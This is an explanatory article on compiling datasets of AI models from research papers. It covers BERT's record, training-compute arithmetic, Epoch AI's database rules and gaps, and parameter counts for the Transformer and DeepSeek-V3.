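# Building datasets of AI models from research papers: size, release date, licence and benchmark results

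## What a model record contains and why researchers keep them

A dataset of AI models is a table with one row, called a model record, for each model. The record gives the model's name, developer, size, release date and licence, the tests its developers ran on it, and often the amount of computing used to train it. The schema lists the fields a record must have and the kind of value each field may take. Researchers fill in these tables from papers, technical reports and web pages, mostly by reading them one at a time. Most published charts of AI progress and many forecasts are based on these records.

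### The record of BERT

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words. BERT is an early and very widely used example. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it at Google on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia by having it recover hidden parts of the text. The table below shows the main fields of a record that Alyafeai, Al-Shaibani and Ghanem (2025), in *MeXtract*, made from that paper to test whether language models can extract such information from papers themselves.

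| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Name | BERT |
| Number of parameters | 340 million |
| Models | BERT-Base, 110 million; BERT-Large, 340 million |
| Architecture | Transformer |
| Context | 512 tokens |
| Year | 2018 |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 |
| Benchmarks | GLUE, SQuAD v1.1, SQuAD v2.0, SWAG, CoNLL-2003 |
| Provider | Google AI |

A parameter, also called a weight, is a number inside the model that training adjusts, and researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit of text that language models process and produce. BERT has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens and takes in at most 512 at a time, the figure in the context field. The architecture is the general design of the network, in this case the Transformer, in which each layer relates the tokens of a passage to one another.

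The BERT paper describes two models, with 110 million and 340 million parameters, but the record's parameter field holds only one number. Alyafeai and colleagues tell annotators to enter the largest model, so they enter 340 million. This rule is easy to apply, and the larger figure suits a researcher studying how large models had become by the end of 2018. The smaller figure is more useful for judging the new method, because Devlin and colleagues made BERT-Base, the smaller model, the same size as OpenAI's earlier model GPT so that readcould compare the two methods on equal terms. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, BERT-Base averaged 79.6 and GPT 75.1.

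A model family is a set of related models that a developer releases together. BERT is a model family, and BERT-Base and BERT-Large are two of its variants. Variants can differ in size, training stage or purpose. The *BERT release* on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, lists the original files, which also include versions that keep capital letters, versions that drop them and a multilingual version. Devlin and colleagues trained other models to study the effect of size, some with as few as three layers, but none of these belongs in the record.

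Sources differ slightly even on the size of a single variant. Hugging Face's *BERT large model (cased)* gives 336 million parameters, while the company's own list gives 340 million for the same file. This 1 percent difference is too small to noticeably affect a trend line, but the threefold difference between the 110 million and 340 million parameter variants can matter.

The date and the licence are harder to record than they look. The BERT paper appeared in October 2018, but *Open Sourcing BERT* (Devlin and Chang, 2018) announced the release on 2 November, and the *BERT* entry in the OSAI Index, a catalogue of how open various models are, also lists November. All three dates give the same year, but the years would differ for a model whose paper appeared in December and whose release followed in January.

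A licence sets out what other people may do with the model, and Apache-2.0 lets them use, change and redistribute it, including commercially. Devlin and colleagues give the address of a code repository but name no licence, so whoever filled in that field had to look beyond the paper. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but the licence may or may not restrict their use, so a record with a single field for "open" mixes up access and licensing.

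A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed way of scoring. The BERT record lists five benchmarks without scores, and adding the scores would require further choices. The paper's abstract gives a score of 93.2 on SQuAD v1.1, a test of answering questions about a passage, but that score came from seven systems working together, after extra training on a second set of questions. A single BERT-Large with the same extra training scored 91.8, so a row that pairs 340 million parameters with 93.2 describes no single model. The variants also differ in benchmark coverage, the set of tests on which a model has recorded scores. Devlin and colleagues published a SQuAD v2.0 result for BERT-Large but none for BERT-Base.

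### Training compute

Size alone is a poor guide to the effort behind a model, because a developer can train a small model for a very long time. Many records therefore have a field for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training took. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, a short rule gives the approximate total:

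training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule of six operations per parameter per token comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. The backward pass, which computes how to change the parameters to reduce the error, takes about four, because each layer needs one round of multiplications to find the change in its own parameters and another to carry the error back to the layer before. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

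Kaplan and colleagues kept the rule this short by leaving out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. By their formula, this computation is a small part of the total as long as the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) is well above one-twelfth of the passage length in tokens. In a model with a width of 1,000, it would add a tenth to the total for passages of 1,200 tokens and double it for passages of 12,000.

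They also left out the embedding parameters, the table that turns each vocabulary entry into a list of numbers. The Chinchilla study of 2022 counted them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out, so "parameters" has different meanings in two standard references. The table is a negligible share of a very large model, but in BERT-Base it has 30,000 × 768 entries, or 23 million, about a fifth of the model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), which still uses the factor of 6, links the omission to systematic errors in estimates for small models.

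"Training tokens" means every token the model processed, including repeats. The European Commission (2025) gives worked examples for eight unnamed models in its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act. One model made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, so the right figure for the formula is the product, about 10 trillion. The examples also show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens.

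Even a clear paper can lead to values for training compute that are almost ten times apart, depending on which model is recorded and how the reader counts tokens. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT for a million steps on batches of 256 passages, with up to 512 tokens in each. That makes 131 billion tokens and, for BERT-Large, 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. But they mention in the appendix that they shortened the passages to 128 tokens for 90 percent of the steps. If the batch stayed at 256 passages, the total falls to about 43 billion tokens and 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a reader who missed that sentence would be wrong by a factor of three. For BERT-Base, the shorter count gives 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

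The rule needs a change for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a minority of their parameters to process each token. These are the model's active parameters, and its total parameters are all those it contains. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large database of models, bases the calculation on the active experts. For a model with 100 billion total parameters, 10 billion active ones and 1 trillion training tokens, the active count gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, while the total count gives 6 × 10²³, which is ten times too high. The memory needed to store the model depends on the total count, so a record needs both counts for estimating compute and memory.

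Two computing totals for the same model can also differ, yet both be correct, because their compilers define training differently. For the most powerful models, the European Commission includes the computing a developer uses to generate private training text, even text the developer then discards. If a company generates 100 samples and keeps ten, all 100 count. The Commission excludes failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. For other models, it counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters.

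### Reported, calculated and estimated values

The parameter count of 340 million in BERT's record is a reported value, since the developers published it. The training compute above is a calculated value, because Devlin and colleagues gave no total but did give the details needed to calculate it. Calculation can also check reported values. By the approximation of Kaplan and colleagues, a standard Transformer has 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding embeddings. BERT-Large has 24 layers and a width of 1,024, which gives 302 million, and the embeddings add about 31 million. The total of 333 million is closer to Hugging Face's 336 million than to the paper's 340 million, which is probably rounded.

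Estimated values rest on indirect evidence. If a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training data, a researcher can roughly estimate its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. Epoch AI uses this method when little else is available, and advises analysts to exclude these estimates from any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute. Including them would partly reproduce the relationship already assumed in making the estimates.

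There is no sharp line between calculating a model's training compute and estimating it. A common method multiplies the number of chips, the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed the run achieved. OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT, an image model, took about 2,500 chip-days on one type of chip. Epoch AI used a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second, which rests on an assumption about the number format, and assumed that the run achieved 30 percent of it. This gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The European Commission assumes 50 percent in its own examples, which would give 1.35 × 10²² FLOP for the same run.

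The possible error in a value depends a good deal on which kind it is. Epoch AI gives its best-documented values a 90 percent interval of a factor of three in either direction, and its most speculative ones a factor of about 31. The European Commission expects developers, who can see their own logs, to come within 30 percent. Charts do not always show these distinctions. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, a public chart that draws on Epoch AI's records, has two categories, "Reported by the developer" and "Estimated by Epoch AI". The second includes careful calculations from published details, guesses from benchmark scores, and values for a few models for which Epoch AI has recorded no method.

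### Doubling time

Once a dataset has enough rows, analysts plot a quantity such as training compute against release date and fit a line. Because the values grow by large factors, they use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step upward is one order of magnitude, a factor of ten. The slope of the line is then in orders of magnitude per year, and most studies convert it into a doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double:

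doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) / slope

A quantity whose slope is *s* orders of magnitude a year multiplies by 10^(*s* × *t*) in *t* years. It doubles when that factor equals 2, which takes log₁₀(2) / *s* years. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.301, multiplying by 12 gives a doubling time of about 3.6 / *s* months. If the largest training run grows from 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in four years, the slope is 0.5 and the doubling time is about 7.2 months.

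The choice between BERT-Base and BERT-Large affects the estimated growth rate. Suppose a line runs from BERT to an imaginary model with 110 billion parameters released three years later. Starting from BERT-Base, the parameter count grows by a factor of 1,000, which gives a slope of 1 and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Starting from BERT-Large, it grows by a factor of about 324, which gives a slope of 0.84 and a doubling time of 4.3 months. In a dataset with hundreds of rows, one such choice hardly moves the line, but a rule applied to every row can move it, especially if model families have more variants, or more widely spaced sizes, in some years than in others.

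### Who uses the records

Forecasters extend the trend lines to judge when training runs of a given size will become likely or affordable. Economists ask how much of the improvement in AI comes from spending more on computing and how much from better methods, and whether a few companies or countries do most of the development. Journalists and the public mostly see the records as charts, such as Our World in Data's, or as single numbers. For example, Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* repeats a finding from a report for governments that the largest training runs probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Regulators use the numbers to decide whom a law covers. The AI Act can impose stricter duties on models above a compute threshold, and the European Commission set a lower threshold to help decide which models count as general-purpose.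 It justified the lower threshold with eight worked examples, all models of very roughly a billion parameters, whose training compute runs from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Because the Commission withheld the models' names, outsiders can check its arithmetic but not the figures it used.

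## Epoch AI's database: how a large record is kept by hand

Unlike the European Commission's examples, Epoch AI's database names each model and often includes the evidence behind its numbers. It covers more than 3,700 models, from 1950 to the present, and Epoch AI describes it as the largest public database of its kind. Staff and collaborators fill in most fields from papers, announcements and news reports, but Epoch AI uses a language model to identify the number format used in training. The language model had an error rate of 4 percent on a test set of 192 models.

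### From a volunteer spreadsheet to 3,700 models

The database began as a spare-time project. *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI* (Henshall, 2024) recounts how Jaime Sevilla, then a doctoral student at the University of Aberdeen, found that nobody was systematically analysing recent trends in machine learning. Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos started reading hundreds of papers. In 2021, they and Juan Felipe Cerón released a table of 139 systems, described in *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (now an Epoch AI publication). They chose to record parameter counts because papers usually gave the number or described the architecture well enough to work it out. They offered $5 for each mistake found or system added, up to $600 in all. Sevilla also asked for volunteers to come to weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter what they found in a spreadsheet.

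The three compilers acknowledged several biases in the table. They had favoured papers in English, and academic papers because companies published less. They had also favoured systems they found interesting and papers with easily available parameter counts, particularly those about models built to test how large a model could be. This last preference can distort measurements of growth by making the typical recent model look larger than it was.

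The volunteers became the first Epoch AI team, and the organisation started in April 2022. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues analysed 238 notable models in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022). By October 2023 Epoch AI had recorded more than 700 models, after adding 240 language models in six months. According to the *Epoch Database Guide*, its manual for contributors at the time, Epoch AI retired the spreadsheet in January 2024 and moved readers to Airtable, an online database service.

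The later jump to more than 3,700 models is partly due to a change of scope. Until July 2025 the documentation covered only notable models, as Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows, but it now covers every model the organisation has recorded, including some that staff found while studying other subjects, such as AI for biology. The current field guide, Epoch AI's *Records*, lists 3,731 models, of which 1,128 meet at least one test of notability. It is therefore fairer to compare the 238 models of 2022 with the 1,128 notable ones, which are a little under five times as many, than with the full total, which is almost sixteen times as many.

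### How a model gets in

Epoch AI's staff find models in literature reviews, conference proceedings, benchmark results, other people's lists and the bibliographies of notable papers. They also run a weekly automated web search for new releases. For its list of the largest models, Epoch AI added an automated search for announcements in languages other than English (*Tracking large-scale AI models*).

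Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out three criteria a model must meet to enter the database. There must be reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning. It must have a component that learns, which rules out programs that only follow fixed rules. And someone must have trained it, which rules out designs that exist only on paper.

Staff then mark the model as notable if it meets any one of these criteria:

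| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Citations | More than 5,000 |
| Training cost | More than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater |
| Use | More than 1 million monthly active users |
| State of the art | Good reason to believe it was the best existing model for a task of genuine interest |
| Historical significance | A significant advance in the history of AI, even without a record score |
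| Staff discretion | At least as notable as models that meet the other criteria |

Epoch AI usually judges whether a model is state of the art by its result on a recognised benchmark. It recognises a benchmark that has at least 100 citations, at least ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Staff can also accept other evidence. For example, they count the weather model GraphCast as state of the art because its developers compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database, although that database is not itself a benchmark.

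The cost threshold rises with the most expensive training run. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a data-analysis project at the University of Calgary, examined a copy of the database from March 2026 in which the highest recorded cost was about $388 million. One percent of that is about $3.9 million, so a new model already had to cost more than the $1 million stated in the rule to meet the threshold.

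Recent papers are less likely to pass the citation test because they have had little time to collect citations. A 2025 model can qualify at once through its cost, number of users or benchmark results, but an influential model that meets none of these criteria may take years to qualify. The set of notable models from a given year can therefore keep growing long after that year ends.

Epoch AI illustrates the rules with examples. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, about a program that learned to play video games, is included because it has more than 5,000 citations and advanced the state of the art. The Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning machines, is also included, even though no single paper describes it, because other sources confirm that it existed. *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application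 to the brain model problem*, a theoretical work on the same kind of machine, is excluded despite its historical importance because it contains no trained model.

In the fourth case, *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, Epoch AI says it left out the small models because they meet none of the notability criteria. But a model no longer has to be notable to enter the database, so the example probably dates from when the documentation covered only notable models.

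### The record of Llama 2-70B

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, describe a family of language models that Meta trained in four sizes, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Epoch AI uses the largest as the worked example in its field guide, because it is one of the best-documented recent models. These are some of the values in its record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2-70B |
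| Organisation | Meta AI |
| Publication date | 2023-07-18 |
| Parameters | 7.0 × 10¹⁰ |
| Training compute | 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Estimation method | Hardware, operation counting |
| Training hardware | NVIDIA A100 SXM4 80 GB |
| Hardware quantity | 1,000 |
| Training time | 1,728 hours |
| Hardware utilisation | 0.4191975017 |
| Training power draw | 795,557 watts |
| Training cost | $1,102,561 (2023 dollars) |
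| Citations | 16,911 |
| Notability criteria | Historical significance, significant use, highly cited, training cost |
| Accessibility | Open weights (restricted use) |
| Confidence | Confident |

Touvron and colleagues gave no total for training compute in FLOP, so Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first starts from the chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran. Meta used 1,720,320 of them for this model. At its peak, an A100 chip performs about 312 trillion operations per second in the number format Epoch AI assumed, and Epoch AI took the run to have achieved 40 percent of that. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so:

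1,720,320 × 3,600 × 311.84 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

The second estimate uses the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Meta trained the model once through 2 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The second result is about 9 percent higher than the first, and the recorded value, 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP, matches their rounded average. This departs slightly from Epoch AI's guidance, which prefers counting operations when a paper has enough detail. The hardware method usually depends on a guess about utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 percent. For Llama 2-70B, that range alone would move the hardware estimate from 5.8 × 10²³ to 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

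The value in the utilisation field was calculated rather than measured, although it has ten decimal places. Dividing 8.1 × 10²³ by the number of operations the chips could have performed at a peak of 312 trillion per second gives exactly this value. Epoch AI evidently assumed 40 percent for one estimate, settled on a total, and then worked back from the total to 41.9 percent. A study of how efficiently companies use their chips would have to exclude this value because it partly reflects Epoch AI's averaging.

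The other three models in the family can be used to check the 40 percent assumption. Touvron and colleagues report the A100 chip-hours used to train each size on 2 trillion tokens. If the rule of six is right, utilisation was about 41 percent for the 7-billion model, 38 percent for the 13-billion, 35 percent for the 34-billion and 43 percent for the 70-billion. Assuming 40 percent throughout would overestimate training compute by about 14 percent for the 34-billion model and underestimate it by 8 percent for the 70-billion. Errors of this size make little difference on a chart that covers many orders of magnitude.

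Taking the wrong number from the paper would cause a larger error. In their text, Touvron and colleagues give a total of 3.3 million chip-hours for all four models. Anyone who used that total for the largest model would get 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost twice the right answer. The record's compiler avoided this by quoting the sentence in the notes and then stating how many of those hours belonged to the 70-billion-parameter model.

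Other fields are calculated too. To estimate power draw, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of the chips, here 400 watts each, by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server hardware and by about 1.09 for cooling and other power use in the building. By this method, a thousand chips draw almost 800 kilowatts. Multiplying the number of chips by the training time gives 1,728,000 chip-hours, which is within half a percent of Meta's figure.

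The record also lists training cost among the reasons why Llama 2-70B is notable, but $1.1 million is well below the $3.9 million threshold that the 1 percent rule implied by March 2026. The label is correct if Epoch AI compares each model with the most expensive one at the time of its release. It may also be left over from a lower threshold. The published rule mentions only the most expensive model "to date", which could mean up to the model's release or up to now. Llama 2-70B qualifies on three other grounds, but a model that qualifies on cost alone could be notable under one reading and not under the other.

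### Notes and confidence labels

Most of this checking is possible because the record has free-text notes next to its main values. In its older guide, Epoch AI told contributors to record the page and the figure or table where they had found each input, and to link to a separate worksheet if the calculation had more than about five terms. It asked reviewers to complete the mandatory fields, look for values far out of line with similar models of the same year, and check more closely where a contributor had claimed high confidence. It did not expect them to repeat all the work.

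Notes are also useful where there is no number. In the March 2026 copy that Malik examined, 1,613 rows had a note on training compute but only 1,379 had a value, so at least 234 models had a note and no estimate. A researcher who downloads only the numerical columns would miss whatever the compilers had found out about these models.

Each record also has a confidence label. Epoch AI defines the three main ones as 90 percent intervals, meaning that the true value should lie inside the range nine times out of ten:

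| Label | Range | Orders of magnitude either way |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | About 0.5 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 1 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | About 1.5 |

For Llama 2-70B, "Confident" means a range from 2.7 × 10²³ to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far wider than the gap between the two estimates. An estimate can keep this label when the utilisation figure is missing, because the plausible values are close together. MedBERT, a medical language model, has more ambiguity. Its developers trained it for a week on one chip but did not report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Records with this much ambiguity can drop to "Likely". "Speculative" is for estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for unpublished facts, as with GPT-4.

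A single label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and describes the least certain of the recorded values. It can therefore understate how certain the other values are. The parameter count of Llama 2-70B, for example, is known to much better than a factor of three. A row can also be labelled "Confident" when it contains only a published parameter count. Filtering the database for confident records therefore produces a set of models with reliable compute values only if the researcher also removes the rows where compute is blank.

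### Filler dates

The publication date in Epoch AI's database can be the date of publication, announcement or release, so it has the same ambiguity as BERT's date. Dates for older or obscure models are often incomplete. If compilers know the month but not the day, they enter the 15th, and if they know only the year, they enter 1 July.

The second rule can create a false July peak in a monthly chart. Suppose developers released 120 models in a year, ten in each month, and compilers know only the release year for two of each month's models. All 24 go to July, so the chart shows 32 models in July and eight in every other month. Entering the 15th doesn't affect a monthly chart but would produce a similar peak in a weekly one.

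Using 1 July as the date does not affect annual totals, and it hardly moves a long trend line, because 1 July is the middle of the year and the errors mostly cancel out. Individual points can still be off by up to six months. If compute is growing by half an order of magnitude a year, a model dated six months too early or too late will appear above or below the trend by a factor of about 1.8. These errors can also change the order of releases, and therefore whether a model appears to have been among the largest of its time.

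None of the published fields records how precise a date is, so a real release on 1 July looks the same as a placeholder. A researcher who needs monthly data can compare the number of rows dated 1 July with the numbers for neighbouring days, then look up the doubtful dates.

### What is missing

Epoch AI publishes the share of models that have a value in each field:

| Field | Models with a value | Share |
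|---|---|---|
| Publication date | 3,718 | almost 100% |
| Organisation | 3,656 | 98% |
| Accessibility | 2,881 | 77% |
| Parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Citations | 1,484 | 40% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Training hardware | 1,199 | 32% |
| Notability criteria | 1,128 | 30% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |
| Hardware utilisation | 63 | 2% |

The meaning of a blank depends on the field. A model with no notability criteria listed has usually met none, and the base model field is blank for every model trained from scratch. For parameters, compute and cost, a blank means nobody has published the figure or staff have not yet worked it out. A chart of training cost covers about one model in seventeen, and these are unlikely to be typical, since estimating cost requires knowing the hardware and how long it ran.

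Epoch AI has been adding models to the database faster than it fills in their details. Between the March 2026 copy and the current field guide, the database gained 494 models and 286 parameter counts, but only 50 values for training compute and one for cost. The share of models with a compute value fell from 43 to 38 percent. Some of the missing values are temporary, because staff often add a compute estimate some time after creating the row, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates*.

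Coverage also depends on the period and the subject. As of June 2026, Epoch AI considered its records most thorough for language and vision models developed since 2018. It had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from that period. From 2010 to 2018 it had 131 language models and 152 vision models, and it called this coverage fair. It had 215 models of all kinds from before 2010, mainly ones that textbooks and reviews mention. The steep rise in recorded language models after 2018 comes partly from real growth and partly from a more thorough search.

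Coverage is thinner in specialised areas such as audio generation, but biology is an exception. Malik counted 375 models with biology as their only domain, against 270 for vision. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) explains that a separate investigation of AI in biology had its results added to the main table. The higher count for biology probably reflects this extra search rather than a larger number of models built in the field.

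Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent new models to its database within days, while less prominent ones may wait for months. On its main page, it gives two weeks as the general limit for major models. The March 2026 copy of the database had 946 models from 2024 but only 538 from 2025, a fall of 43 percent. Most of that fall is probably due to delays in entering models, so it is best to leave the last year or so off any chart of model counts.

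The file also needs cleaning before use. Malik removed 15 duplicate rows and found that the country field often repeats a name. The United States appeared alone in 1,041 rows, twice in 199 and three times in 55. A script that searches for an exact match to the country's name would miss 254 American models.

### Definitions that change between pages and months

Epoch AI explains its terms in several places and has not kept them all in step. The table compares the wording on its pages during 2026:

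| Page | "Highly cited" | "Frontier model" |
|---|---|---|
| Overview of the documentation, June | – | Top 10 by training compute at release |
| Inclusion rules, June | More than 5,000 citations | – |
| Main database page, July | More than 1,000 citations | Top 10 |
| Main database page, November | More than 1,000 citations | Top 5 |
| Current field guide | – | Top 5 |

The main page sets the citation threshold for notability at 1,000, but the inclusion rules set it at 5,000. A paper with 3,000 citations and no other claim to notability would therefore qualify only under the main page. The lower threshold is older. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón used it as a guide in 2021, and it was still the rule in the contributors' manual of 2023 and 2024. The inclusion rules are more detailed and were probably revised later, so 5,000 is the better guide to current practice.

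Epoch AI's newest pages define a frontier model as one that ranked in the top five by compute when it was released. Its main page still said top ten in July, but Epoch AI had changed it by November. Every model in the top five is also in the top ten, so the stricter rule should have shortened the list considerably. Yet Malik found 137 frontier models in March, and Epoch AI now counts 138. Either the list already followed the top-five rule and staff corrected the description, or they changed the description and have not yet updated the list. A researcher can find out which by sorting the models by date and working out the ranking from the compute values.

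Epoch AI's documents have a smaller inconsistency about training compute. The field guide defines it as the total for initial training and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), but the estimation guidance puts fine-tuning in a separate column. This makes little difference for most models from the time of Llama 2, but it matters more for models that use a lot of compute in the later stages of training.

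Citing the database is not enough to let someone else repeat an analysis, because the data keeps changing. Staff add models almost daily, and Epoch AI releases a new version of the public file every day. Citation counts update automatically at the start of each month, which can push an old paper over the threshold for notability. The recommended citation includes the date of access, but it links to the documentation rather than to a saved copy of the data. Epoch AI's script for loading the data reads the latest public file, so running the same analysis a month later can give a different result.

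The remedy is to save the file and its documentation pages on the day of the analysis, since a column can keep its name while its meaning changes. Before June 2024, "Confident" meant that the compilers had made no significant assumptions, and it had no numerical range. According to its manual from that period, Epoch AI also measured the training data of language models in words. The formula for training compute needs tokens, and a text usually has more tokens than words, so someone who uses the word count from an old copy will get too low a result.

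## Two papers with several parameter counts: the 2017 Transformer and DeepSeek-V3

A model's parameter count is usually easier to find than its training compute, but readers can get several counts from the same paper, depending on which parts of the model they include. The original Transformer and DeepSeek-V3 are good test cases because their developers published enough detail for outsiders to redo the count.

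### Counting the Transformer layer by layer

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the Transformer as a system for translating text. An encoder processes the original sentence, and a decoder produces the translation one token at a time. They trained two models and reported 65 million parameters for the base model and 213 million for the big model.

The big model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and a width of 1,024, meaning that it represents each token as 1,024 numbers. Each layer contains smaller units called sublayers. An attention sublayer relates tokens to one another through 16 "heads" working in parallel. Each head multiplies the full 1,024 numbers by three matrices, each of which reduces them to 64. Put side by side, the 16 heads' matrices of each kind make one matrix of 1,024 × 1,024, and a fourth matrix of that size combines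 the results:

4 × 1,024 × 1,024 ≈ 4.2 million parameters

A feed-forward sublayer then expands each token's 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and reduces them to 1,024 again:

2 × 1,024 × 4,096 ≈ 8.4 million parameters

An encoder layer has one attention sublayer and one feed-forward sublayer, with 12.6 million parameters between them. A decoder layer has a second attention sublayer, which relates the translation to the original sentence, so it has 16.8 million. Six layers of each type have 176 million in total, and the remaining small terms in the layers add about 0.1 million. The shortcut of 12 × layers × width², which worked for BERT, would give 151 million because it counts only one attention sublayer per layer.

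The remaining parameters come from the vocabulary. A translation model needs a table that turns tokens of the original language into lists of numbers, another for tokens of the translation, and a final matrix that turns the decoder's output into a score for every possible next token. Vaswani and colleagues used one matrix for all three. Their English-German vocabulary had about 37,000 tokens, so the shared matrix has about 38 million entries (37,000 × 1,024). That brings the total to 214 million, compared with the 213 million they report.

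The sentence about sharing is easy to miss. A reader who assumed three separate matrices would count 290 million parameters, 36 percent more than the reported figure.

No single vocabulary size accounts for the reported parameter counts of both the base and big models. Vaswani and colleagues give the size only approximately, and each thousand tokens adds about a million parameters to the big model, so a vocabulary of about 36,000 tokens would explain the remaining difference of 1 million. The same method gives the base model 63 million parameters, 2 million fewer than they report, and matching their figure would require a vocabulary of about 41,000 tokens. An outsider therefore cannot reproduce the published counts exactly.

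The big model also has a different size for each pair of languages. Vaswani and colleagues report 213 million parameters alongside their English-German results. For English-French, they used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which gives 209 million parameters. Their highest translation score, 41.8, is for English-French, so a record that pairs it with 213 million parameters combines two separately trained models, although the size is off by only about 2 percent.

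### How a wrong count can match

Epoch AI uses the same model as a worked example for people who need to estimate a parameter count from a description of the architecture. Its result is 2.1 × 10⁸, which it describes as matching the reported 213 million. But it reaches this total by a different route:

| Part of the model | Count from the paper's dimensions | Epoch AI's example |
|---|---|---|
| 18 attention sublayers | 75 million | 22 million |
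| 12 feed-forward sublayers | 101 million | 101 million |
| Vocabulary matrices | 38 million | 92 million |
| Total | 214 million | 215 million |

The example treats the input to each attention head as 64 numbers wide, but in the paper the input is 1,024 wide and 64 is the width of the head's output. This error undercounts the attention sublayers by 53 million parameters. The example also counts three separate vocabulary matrices instead of one shared matrix, which adds 61 million, and uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens instead of 37,000, which removes 7 million. The errors nearly cancel, so the example's total is only about 1 million higher than the count from the paper's dimensions.

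A matching total is therefore weak evidence that a count is right. Checking the parts separately, or applying the same method to another variant, is a better test. For example, Epoch AI's method gives about 78 million parameters for the base model, with an input width of 64 and three matrices for 30,000 tokens, which is well above the reported 65 million.

The errors do not cancel when the same assumptions are used to estimate training compute. Looking up a token in a table takes no multiplication, so the two extra tables add to the size but not to the compute, and they do not offset the missing attention parameters. Epoch AI estimates 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The same method gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ with the dimensions in the paper, so the published estimate is 28 percent too low.

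The batch size could cause another error. Each training step used about 25,000 tokens of original text and 25,000 tokens of translation. Each matrix in the layers processes only about 25,000 tokens per step, because the encoder handles the original and the decoder handles the translation. Using the combined 50,000 would wrongly double the estimate from 9.6 × 10¹⁸ to 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, although the result would be closer to the 2.3 × 10¹⁹ that Vaswani and colleagues give. They multiplied the training time by the number of chips and an assumed speed of 9.5 trillion operations per second for each chip. If 9.6 × 10¹⁸ is right, each chip achieved about 4 trillion operations per second.

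### DeepSeek-V3's total and active parameters

DeepSeek-V3 is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from a Chinese company. DeepSeek (2024) reports 671 billion total parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion for each token. Both numbers are correct, so anyone compiling a dataset with only one field for size has to choose between two values that differ by a factor of 18.

The gap comes from the feed-forward part of the model. In 58 of its 61 layers, DeepSeek-V3 has 257 small feed-forward networks, called experts, where an ordinary Transformer has one large network. One expert processes every token. A small component called a router chooses eight of the other 256 for each token, and the remaining 248 stay idle. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the dimensions of each layer, and they are enough to work out both counts:

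| Part of the model | Total, billions | Active for one token, billions |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output vocabulary matrices | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.41 | 11.41 |
| Ordinary feed-forward networks, first 3 layers | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Experts and routers, 58 layers | 656.57 | 23.10 |
| All parts | 671.0 | 37.6 |

Almost 98 percent of the parameters are in the experts, and each token uses nine of every 257 experts. The attention sublayers have the same parameter count in both columns because every token passes through all of them.

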